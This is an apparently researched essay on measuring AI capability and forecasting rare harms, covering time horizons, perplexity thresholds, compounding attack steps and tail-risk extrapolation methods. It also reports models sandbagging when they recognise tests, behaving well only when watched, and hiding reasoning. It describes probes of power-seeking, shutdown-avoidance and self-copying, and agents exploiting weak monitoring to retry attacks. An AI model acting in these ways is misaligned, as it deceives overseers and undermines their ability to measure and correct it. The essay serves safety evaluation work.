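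A time horizon in hours has a meaning outside the test, but METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR can estimate a horizon precisely only if some of its tasks are too hard for the model, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones. This measure of capability is therefore least certain for the most capable models, which are also the closest to any dangerous limit.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a third measure in November 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Lower values mean better predictions. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about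 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If these scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 47% between GPT-3.5 and the recent model.

Pachocki links a loss below 0.8 to major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and expects more between 0.70 and 0.68. He stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which values. Perplexity might therefore rank models correctly without predicting harm at the next level.

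On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared capability thresholds based on perplexity "alongside other evaluations" in *People must remain in control of the future*. To go beyond the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people could still monitor its models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed OpenAI's openness, but objected that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing code and behaving well. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind his objection, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

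| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models differ by 22 points in capability but have almost the same loss, so a plot of incidents against loss would barely separate them along the loss axis. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores below both o1 and o3, so a limit based only on loss would have blocked it before it blocked the more capable o3.

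Kaplan also argues that developers under a limit could change their training methods to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. They might also shift effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If so, perplexity does not capture part of the cause of harm, as well as part of the capability.

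The two companies disagree less than this exchange suggests. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity omits later training and is hard to compare between laboratories that use different test data. He also noted that perplexity has an unknown floor, since no model can predict text perfectly. Near that floor, small improvements in loss would correspond to large gains in ability. Both companies want more than one measure. Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures is a sensible basis for policy, but they tend to rise together, so a researcher would need many more models to separate their effects.

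The curve OpenAI published is also open to some doubt. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. thezvi also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, which thezvi doubts but considers possible. For some harms, a single model's capability may be the wrong variable to use, and researchers have modelled the success of attacks on AI models as a function of the capability gap between attacker and target.

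### When tests lag behind capability

Even with a good scale, capability estimates can be too low if the tests miss some of what a system can do. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place dangerous capability on a single scale and call a system's true level y. Evaluators test for different levels, and their estimate is the highest level any test has shown the system can reach. The model assumes no false alarms, so the estimate never exceeds y.

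How far the estimate falls short depends on the test sensitivity, r, the rate at which tests detect capability at each level. The probability that the estimate is no higher than some level x is:

Pr(estimate ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from x to y

If sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, the average shortfall settles at about 1/k. Once a system at level y has passed a danger threshold y*, the chance that evaluators have not yet noticed is exp(−k(y − y*)), which shrinks as y rises.

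Bova and colleagues illustrate this with a danger scale from 0 to 10 and a threshold at 5. Their results correspond to sensitivities of about 2 for good tests and 0.5 for weak ones. If danger increases by one unit per time step, good tests detect the crossing after 0.5 steps on average and weak tests after 1.5. Weak tests have just under a 10% chance of still having missed it when the system reaches 10.

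If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because evaluators lacked the resources to write harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10% for the good tests and 40% for the weak ones. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested range, the chance exceeds 80% for both, because the sensitivity of the easier tests no longer matters.

This drop can also make a steady rise in harm look like a hockey stick. Suppose the tests are the weak ones and harm rises in a straight line with true danger. As true danger goes from 2 to 6, the average estimate rises by about 3.4 units, but from 6 to 10 it rises by only 1.3, although harm increases by the same amount in both ranges. On a graph of harm against estimated danger, the line becomes about two and a half times steeper near the point where the tests weaken. An analyst could mistake that bend for a threshold in the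 AI systems.

Tests might well become less sensitive at high levels of capability. Bova and colleagues point to competition, which leaves less time and money for testing, and to models that deliberately underperform when they recognise a test. Evaluators also have to divide their effort. If they test only just beyond the current frontier, their underestimate grows over time, but if they test only near the threshold, they may miss the trend leading up to it.

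The numbers are illustrative, since Bova and colleagues could not work out sensitivities from real evaluations and expect some of their assumptions to fail in practice. For example, dangerous capabilities may not fit on one scale, and real tests do produce false alarms. Still, the model gives a reason to think that developers detect a threshold crossing after it happens, unless they act on a forecast.

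### Harms that need many successful steps

Some harms require a long series of successes. Suppose an agent must complete 50 steps to break into a network, and each step succeeds with probability s. If the steps are independent and the agent has only one try at each, the attack succeeds with probability s^50. The table compares this with shorter and longer attacks.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 50 steps | 500 steps |
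|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 59% | 0.5% | practically 0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 8% | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |

When success on each step rises from 0.90 to 0.99, an improvement of a tenth, success on the 50-step attack increases more than a hundredfold. The formula contains no threshold, and the same smooth improvement produces a rise at a different point for each length of attack. When 50-step attacks usually succeed, 5-step attacks have long been routine and 500-step attacks are still rare. The lack of successes on the longest attacks is therefore weak evidence of how soon they will become feasible.

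Retries greatly increase the attack's chance of success. If the agent can try each step twice, a success rate of 0.90 per try becomes 0.99 per step, and the 50-step attack succeeds 61% of the time instead of 0.5%. A monitor that detects the first failed attempt and stops the agent would prevent the second try, but the agent can still retry if staff have too many alarms to answer. Weaker oversight can therefore raise the success rate as much as a more capable model can.

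The most doubtful assumption is that steps succeed or fail independently. If one missing skill causes most failures, an agent with that skill may complete every step, while an agent without it may never finish. An average success rate of 0.90 per step could then mean that 90% of attacks complete every step. The s^50 curve would be far too low at 0.90 and too steep above it.

### Jumps that come from the scoring

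Because errors compound over long chains, an ability can also seem to appear suddenly in a test. In the early 2020s, researchers reported that language models gained some abilities abruptly as they grew. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring metric. If a test gives credit only when every token is correct, a model that gets 90% of tokens right will almost never get credit for a 50-token answer, while a model that gets 99% right will get it more than half the time.

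Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family of models. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of whether the whole answer was right, the sudden jumps in performance became gradual improvements. With larger test sets, they also found small success rates where earlier researchers had seen zero. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 37% chance of getting every problem wrong on a 200-problem test.

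Schaeffer's argument explains many jumps, but it doesn't show that every ability improves smoothly. Later research found that on some tasks, models perform no better than random guessing until their pretraining loss falls below a particular value, and then start to improve, even on continuous measures. Multiple-choice scores can also be hard to predict from loss, because they depend on whether the right answer gets more probability than each of the wrong ones. A model can assign steadily more probability to the right answer without any change in its score until that answer becomes the most probable option.

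It also offers limited reassurance about harm. Partial credit makes sense for a maths test, but an attacker who needs 50 steps to breach a hospital's systems causes no breach by completing 49. For such harms, the all-or-nothing metric is the relevant one, and the sharp rise is real. Evaluators can get earlier warning by measuring success on each step than by waiting for complete attacks.

### Agents that fail at a steady rate

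The step formula treats a task as a series of separate obstacles, but the risk of failure can also accumulate continuously. Ord proposed the simplest version in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), in which an agent faces a constant hazard: each additional minute of task length carries the same chance of failure. He measures length by how long the task takes a human. The agent then succeeds on a task of length t with probability:

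S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here h is the agent's half-life, the same quantity as METR's 50% time horizon. An agent with a half-life of one hour would succeed on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

Under this model, an agent would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about 1/69 as long, which is roughly ten minutes for an agent with a 12-hour half-life. If half-lives double every seven months, as Ord assumed, agents would reach 99% success at a given task length about three and a half years after they reached 50%.

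METR's own results already differed somewhat from this prediction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while Ord's model predicts a factor of about three. Agents failed more often on short tasks than a constant hazard implies.

Researchers then tried a more flexible formula, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^κ)

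The scale c sets the typical task length at which the agent fails. The shape κ equals 1 if the hazard is constant and is below 1 if the hazard falls as a task continues. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Hamilton estimated a κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans. METR's ratios of four to six would correspond to a κ between about 0.63 and 0.82, which is within Hamilton's range for models. In 2026 Ord concluded that agents probably don't have a constant hazard after all.

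But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* shows that differences between tasks can also produce a falling hazard, so the fall in these data need not mean that an agent becomes safer as it works. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the rest, with a constant hazard on every task. About 28% of attempts would fail in the first hour, but only about 7% of those still running after ten hours would fail in the next hour, because almost all of them would be on the easier tasks.

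METR's curves combine results from different tasks, so they cannot show whether this explanation is correct or the hazard really falls. Repeated runs of the same task can show this, much as giving the same animals the same dose again can show whether their responses depend on fixed tolerances or chance.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied task length more deliberately and collected 10,664 agent runs. For each of 36 combinations of model and task, it tested whether a geometric decline, a straight line or a threshold best fitted the success rates. In a geometric decline, which is the discrete version of Ord's constant hazard, each extra unit of length cuts success by the same proportion. This fitted best in 28 combinations. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to a critical length and then failing. The type of task affected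 the rate of decline almost as much as the choice of model.

Although there are only eight such cases, they matter because they include strong models with almost perfect records on shorter tasks. A company that tested such a model on one-hour tasks and then assigned it three-hour ones could see failures jump with no change in the model. If the hazard were constant, the company could predict the new failure rate from the old one. Neither curve gives an incident rate directly, because most agents that fail a task just produce nothing useful rather than cause an incident.

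### Failures that trigger other failures

An agent's mistake can spread when other systems use its output. One agent might write a false entry in a shared database, for example, and others might act on it. Suppose each failure causes k further failures on average. One original failure leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on, so the expected total is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k), if k is below 1

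The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. The sum diverges at k = 1, and above 1 a chain of failures can keep growing until there are no more systems to affect or somebody stops it.

A company can raise k, the average number of new errors each error causes, to 1 by connecting more agents, even if it doesn't use a more capable model. If ten agents read each output and each has a 5% chance of turning an error into a new one, k is 0.5. With 20 agents, k is 1. Better models that pass on fewer errors would lower k, but it could still rise overall if people connect enough additional agents because the models are better.

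Chains of failures vary a lot around the average. If the number of further failures each failure causes follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for independent rare events), 41% of original failures cause no others even at k = 0.9. At k = 1.1, about 82% of chains still die out by themselves. A company could therefore cross the critical value and see mostly ordinary, contained failures for some time before an enormous one.

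*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superintelligence, uses the same kind of threshold to argue more broadly that AI progress could look smooth on a graph like METR's and still lead to an abrupt change. Its analogy is a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron releases others. Adding a little uranium can raise the average number released from just below one to just above one, and the reaction then runs away instead of petering out, even though the physics of each collision is the same.

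Its main evidence that intelligence has such thresholds is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are three or four times larger but have much the same parts. They grew gradually as our ancestors evolved, yet only humans have gone to the moon. The website suggests that AI systems able to build better AI systems are another likely source of a threshold, because each improvement would make the next one easier.

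The comparison with fission shows that gradual changes can have abrupt results, but it gives no reason to expect a threshold at any particular level of AI capability. The website acknowledges that nobody knows how far away the thresholds are, and that language and science, which may have been thresholds for humans, might not be for AI, since language models had some knowledge of both from the start. Human evolution is also only one case, so it is weak evidence about a technology that developers train quite differently.

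OpenAI's experience with mathematics is a closer example. Pachocki writes that the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, which began to solve them one after another. He thinks research on pretraining methods could see a similar burst of discoveries as early as 2027. In mathematics, a change of a few hundredths in the loss led to a sudden jump in successes, but this doesn't show how the rate of failures would change.

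Reactor operators can measure how strongly neutrons multiply while the reaction is still under control. As k approaches 1, the inverse of the total, 1 − k, falls in a straight line towards zero, so operators can predict the critical point before they reach it. AI developers lack this advantage. A company could measure k for its agents if it traced which failures had caused which others, but there is no agreed way to measure k for AI systems that improve AI systems.

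### Capability and authority

The damage from a compromised AI system depends on what people allow it to do. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) builds an economic model in which firms give more capable systems more authority, meaning access to data, connections to other software and permission to act. The central assumption is that authority a(θ) does not decrease as capability θ increases. In the main version, authority rises in direct proportion to capability, so a(θ) = θ.

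If a firm deploys AI to an extent α and attackers succeed, the damage is:

L = λ × α × a(θ)

The factor λ measures how badly a breach hurts the firm, and good containment lowers λ. The firm spends d on defence, so the probability of a breach is α/(α + d). Choi assumes that the firm chooses deployment and defence to maximise its profit. Once the stakes are high enough to justify any defence, the breach probability at the profit-maximising choice is 1/√(λθ).

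In this model, more capable systems suffer fewer breaches because the firm has more to lose and protects them better. The table shows the result for a firm with λ = 2 and a value of 2 for organisational readiness, another factor in Choi's formula that makes AI more profitable.

| Capability θ | Breach probability | Damage per unit deployed | Deployment α | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
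| 1 | 71% | 2 | 1.17 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 35% | 8 | 1.34 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 25% | 16 | 3.00 | 12.0 |

A count of breaches would show the risk falling by almost two-thirds, while the expected loss increased sevenfold. The result in the table that interests Choi most is that the firm deploys less AI as capability rises from 1 to 2, because the added security burden outweighs the added productivity.

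The link between capability and damage disappears if the firm gives each system only the access its task requires, whatever the system's ability. Authority, breach probability and damage per unit deployed then stay constant as θ rises. Deploying more AI would still increase the firm's total losses, but only through greater exposure. Choi's finding about reduced deployment also no longer holds when λ is 1 or less, because losses from breaches are then small enough that it is always worth using more AI as it improves.

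Whether breaches become less likely depends on how well defence keeps up with deployment. In the main version, a firm can offset wider deployment by increasing its defence in proportion. Choi also considers the case where each new agent or connection is harder to defend than the last. Breaches then become more likely as deployment grows, and the total can rise because breaches are more frequent as well as more severe.

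Choi presents the assumption that authority rises with capability as a description of some firms, not a general law. He cites a 2026 Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, and IBM's finding that 97% of organisations with AI-related security incidents lacked proper access controls. As he says, neither figure shows that the assumption is true. The IBM figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of organisations that had no incident lacked the same controls.

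### Failures that become rarer with competence

Greater ability should reduce harm from simple mistakes. If one uncorrected error in a 50-step task is enough to cause harm, the chance of harm is 1 − s^50, where s is the chance of success on each step. Raising s from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the chance of harm from 99.5% to 39%. This is the same calculation as for the attack, but here the agent's failures cause the harm. Better agents may also recover more often. In METR's comparison of unsuccessful runs, newer models adapted to their mistakes much more than GPT-4, which tended to repeat unsuccessful actions. Analysts also attribute a falling share of incidents in public data to weak capability.

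People can cancel this benefit by giving agents harder work. An agent with a success rate of 0.90 per step has a 41% chance of making an error in a 5-step task, and one with 0.99 has a 39% chance in a 50-step task. The incident rate therefore falls tenfold if exposure is counted in steps, but hardly changes if it is counted in tasks.

Some evidence suggests that misaligned behaviour also becomes less common in larger models. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Kaplan cites automated misalignment scores of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, in order of increasing size. Lower scores mean less misalignment. But Kaplan warns that larger models are better at recognising tests, so they may behave well because they know someone is checking. He also accepts that they can do more reasoning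 without writing it down, which makes bad intentions harder to find.

Published results may exaggerate the improvement. Bova and colleagues note that developers competing to look safe have a reason to favour tests of risks that decline with capability. Those results could then improve from one model to the next while the risks they leave out grow.

Total harm can follow a U-shaped curve if some harms fall with capability while others rise. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million ordinary steps a year, and one in a thousand of their mistakes causes an accident. Criminals also use the company's models to attempt 100 attacks a year, each requiring 50 successful steps.

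| Success per step | Accidents | Successful attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 0.5 | 100.5 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 7.7 | 57.7 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 60.5 | 70.5 |
| 0.999 | 1 | 95.1 | 96.1 |

The first and last rows have almost the same total, but nearly all the incidents are accidents in the first row and attacks in the last. An analyst who had only the first two totals would see a fall of more than 40% and might expect it to continue. Sorting the same incidents by cause would show that successful attacks had already risen from about one every two years to almost eight a year.

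## Tests that extrapolate from near-failures

Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to predict rare failures during deployment from tests in which nothing failed. They keep the model fixed and increase only the volume of use, so their curves show how harm changes with use rather than with capability.

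### What a query reveals when nothing goes wrong

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 requests for dangerous information and it refuses all of them. The result would look the same whether the riskiest request gets a harmful answer once in 2,000 tries or once in 2 billion. To tell these cases apart, the tester can estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, the chance that one sampled response to it shows a given unwanted behaviour. This probability measures how close a query is to causing a failure, much as time-to-collision measures how close two cars came to crashing.

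In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) mostly measured p without sampling any responses. They took one harmful sentence and multiplied the probabilities that the model assigned to its tokens. A single pass through the model gives this number, even if it is one in a trillion. But this measure ignores the many other sentences in which the model could give the same information.

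The team also used two broader measures. One was the probability of a single revealing keyword, given the words leading up to it. The other was the share of sampled responses that contained the keyword anywhere. Sampling is closest to real use, but it takes thousands of responses per query when p is small.

### From the riskiest queries to a forecast

The forecasting method, which Jones and colleagues call the Gumbel-tail method, has five steps:

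1. Draw a set of test queries at random from the kind of queries that the model will receive in deployment, and estimate p for each.
2. Convert each p into an elicitation score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. Among 1,000 queries, the highest score stands for roughly the 1-in-1,000 query and the tenth-highest for the 1-in-100 query.
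4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. Extend the line to the 1-in-n query, whose score is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert the score back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

A straight line on this scale means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the 1-in-100 query has a p of 0.000001 and the 1-in-1,000 query has a p of 0.0001. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. The 1-in-100,000 query is two more tenfold steps away, so dividing by 1.5 twice more gives a −ln p of 4.1, or a p of about 0.017.

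| Queries | −ln p of the riskiest | Score ψ | p of the riskiest | Chance of at least one harmful response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 | 0.013% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 | 0.13% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.0022 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.065 | 73% |

The last column assumes that the model answers each query once and that the same line describes all queries, including those rarer than one in a million. The average p is then about 1.3 in a million. This is the incident rate in every row of the table, and only exposure changes between rows. A tester who sends 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no harmful response, but if a million users send one query each, at least one of them would probably get a harmful response.

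The highest p and the chance of any harmful response measure different risks. With enough use, a harmful response can become almost certain even if every query has a low p. The highest p matters more when an attacker can repeatedly send a query that works.

Extreme value theory, which the near-collision studies also use, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest value in a large sample tends towards one of three distributions. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of S falls in a straight line at high scores. Choosing it means setting the shape parameter ξ in the near-collision formula to zero. Jones and colleagues justify that choice by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's loss falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power increases. Drawing more queries and keeping the riskiest is also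 a kind of optimisation, so they expected a similar pattern. The analogy makes the straight line plausible, but whether a given behaviour follows it has to be tested.

Small errors in the test data cause larger errors in the forecast as the line extends. If the 1-in-1,000 query in the example had a p of 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.039, and with a p of 0.00005 it would be 0.006. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but ten is still a small number.

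### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse, using ten harmful requests about dangerous chemicals and nine about biological agents. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out each answer. The team measured p for these queries on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not gone through safety training. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

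They compared the results with a log-normal baseline, which assumes that the scores of all queries follow a normal distribution. Its mean and spread depend mostly on ordinary queries, whereas the Gumbel-tail line uses only the riskiest queries. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
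|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a cut-off | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1.3 | 2.5 |

For the highest p, the Gumbel-tail forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. A developer who relies on an underestimate can end up releasing a dangerous model. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets, and 86% of those that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

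Some forecasts were far off. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these errors probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. But if a model has a billion users, forecasting one in a billion for something that happens once in 100,000 tries is still a serious mistake.

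In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, the team sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the keyword. When no test query had a p above 0.5 but a deployment query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often the method gave false alarms.

The team also tried the method on misaligned actions. They wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company gives a model before users arrive, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The method's average error in the highest p was 0.06 orders of magnitude, against 0.12 for the baseline. In the harder cases, where no test prompt had led the model to favour the misaligned answer, the errors were 0.19 for the method and 0.28 for the baseline.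 These probabilities were much higher than those of exact harmful sentences, which left less room for large errors. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also not match what a model does in open-ended work, as Jones and colleagues point out.

They suggest also using the method after release. A company could track the highest p among the queries received so far and forecast how much longer the model could run before the risk became too high. This would give the company a safety margin measured in usage, which it could update as new kinds of query arrived.

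All of these tests favoured the method by drawing the test and deployment queries from the same generator. The attackers did not adapt to the model, and the queries did not change over time. The deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the test sets, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would require running a billion queries.

### Noise, curvature and missing kinds of query

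Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out mathematically where the forecast goes wrong. For the highest score in deployment, the error is approximately:

forecast − actual = noise + curvature − missing kinds of query

The noise comes from random sampling. The riskiest of 1,000 test queries might actually be a 1-in-500 query or a 1-in-5,000 query, but the method always puts it near 1 in 1,000. This error has the same distribution for every model, apart from its scale. With ten points, it makes the forecast too high on average, even if the true line is straight. For a test set of 44 queries and a deployment of 891, the average forecast equals the score expected from about 2.7 times as many deployment queries. This bias may be one reason only 34% of the original forecasts were too low.

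The curvature depends on the model. The forecast is too high if the scores of rarer queries rise more slowly than the line, and too low if they rise faster. A larger test set reduces this error when the curve straightens among rarer queries, as it does for a normal distribution, but it helps less with some other shapes.

Kinds of query missing from the test set always lower the forecast. Suppose that in the worked example, one query in 10,000 used an unusual trick that raised p to 0.5. A test set of 1,000 would have a 90% chance of containing no such query, and in that case the fitted line would still give 0.017 for a deployment of 100,000. The deployment would contain about ten of these queries, so the true highest p would be at least 0.5, about 30 times the forecast. Fitting a different curve would not solve this problem, because the common queries may carry no information about the rare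 ones.

Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the method on real user messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. For 85,601 prompts labeled toxic in the dataset, they measured the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. They tested six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. With 44 test prompts, the forecast for every model was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true highest probability was 5 to 246 times the median forecast.

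These figures describe the worst deployment size for each model, and the 44-prompt test set is smaller than any Jones and colleagues used. The result also depends on the behaviour being forecast. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast five scores on WildChat from 5,000 test prompts, the forecasts for four of them, including response length and an automatic toxicity rating, were too high on average. They suspect that such scores have a ceiling, which the fitted line extends past.

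Whether a forecast is too low or too high can depend on the size of the test. In forecasts of offensive first words from the smallest Qwen3 model, each for a deployment ten times larger than the test, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't correct the forecast by always adding the same margin.

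### Training a model to fail predictably

Because the shape of the tail is a property of the model, Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. At every training step, they randomly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set, measure the error and adjust the model to reduce it. Ordinary safety training may not reduce this error, because if it lowers all the scores by the same factor, the tail keeps its shape and the forecast may remain too low.

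A model can also become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. The main language experiment was a game in which the model had to keep a password secret from users trying to extract it. In one version without a safeguard against this problem, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore corrects a query's score only if doing so would lower that query's risk.

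With this restriction, training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. The typical forecast was off by a factor of about 57 before the training and 1.8 after it. Training the model directly to leak less, or correcting its forecasts afterwards, reduced the squared error by less than a factor of 6. The new training also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as direct safety training did.

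The advantage was less clear in a second setting, a simulated grid in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. Forecast training reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, but training the agent only to perform better reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method pulled ahead only after a further correction to the forecasts, reducing the error by a factor of 52, compared with 26 for ordinary training.

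On the toxic WildChat prompts, the first training runs damaged the models so badly that most of their replies to ordinary questions consisted of asterisks. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count the improved forecasts from those runs as evidence. A version that limits how far training can move the scores improved the forecasts on 33 of 40 held-out sets of prompts and cut the squared error to about a third. Those models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

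Training against a risk score can also make the score less meaningful. The password score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have improved its score by revealing the password later in the reply. To check for this, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several versions of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained version leaked it in none.

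A more basic limit of the method is that the training queries must already include the rare kinds that cause trouble. In one experiment, the test sets contained only the mildest family of attacks, while the deployments contained the others. Training still improved the forecasts about 59-fold, but the training examples had the same mismatch. A company can prepare this way for an attack it knows to be rare, but not for one that nobody has thought of.

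### Measuring rare failures directly

Extrapolation is useful when a failure is too rare to observe, but researchers can often make failures common enough to count. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by asking five models the same 313 harmful questions many times, without trying to bypass their safety training.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer in one try | With at least one in 10,000 tries |
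|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The single try used each model's most likely response, and the 10,000 tries used random sampling. Two models with identical results on the single try differed by ten percentage points over 10,000 tries. A conventional test with one try per question would have missed both this difference and the scale of the problem.

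Sampling 10,000 responses to every question takes a lot of computing power, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. A harmful response that is 1,000 times more likely from the copy counts as one-thousandth of a response. This method gave estimates similar to those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also doesn't require choosing one harmful sentence in advance, as Jones and colleagues did to save computing power. But it requires access to the model's internals, and another AI model has to judge correctly which responses are harmful.

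Angell and colleagues used the same technique to test how much wording matters. They had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one question about spreading prejudice, the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the riskiest rewording. A forecast based on one set of phrasings may therefore not apply to users who phrase things differently.

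The team then used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. This test was easier than the earlier ones because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and the random split probably put rewordings of the same question in both.

Other researchers focus on risky queries instead of risky responses. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses a small number of trials to learn which inputs tend to cause mistakes and then samples more of those. It estimates error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Ordinary random sampling would need about 100 million trials to measure a 0.01% error rate that precisely.

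In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) approach rare failures in stages. They studied two behaviours that waste computing power: responses of at least 20,000 tokens and responses that repeat themselves almost endlessly. Their method requires only sending prompts and reading the replies, so it also works on commercial models.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, they began with 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth that produced the longest responses, all at least 878 tokens long. They generated variations on these prompts and again kept the top tenth, which raised the minimum to 1,719 tokens. A third round raised it to 8,118. In the final group, about a third of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was:

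0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

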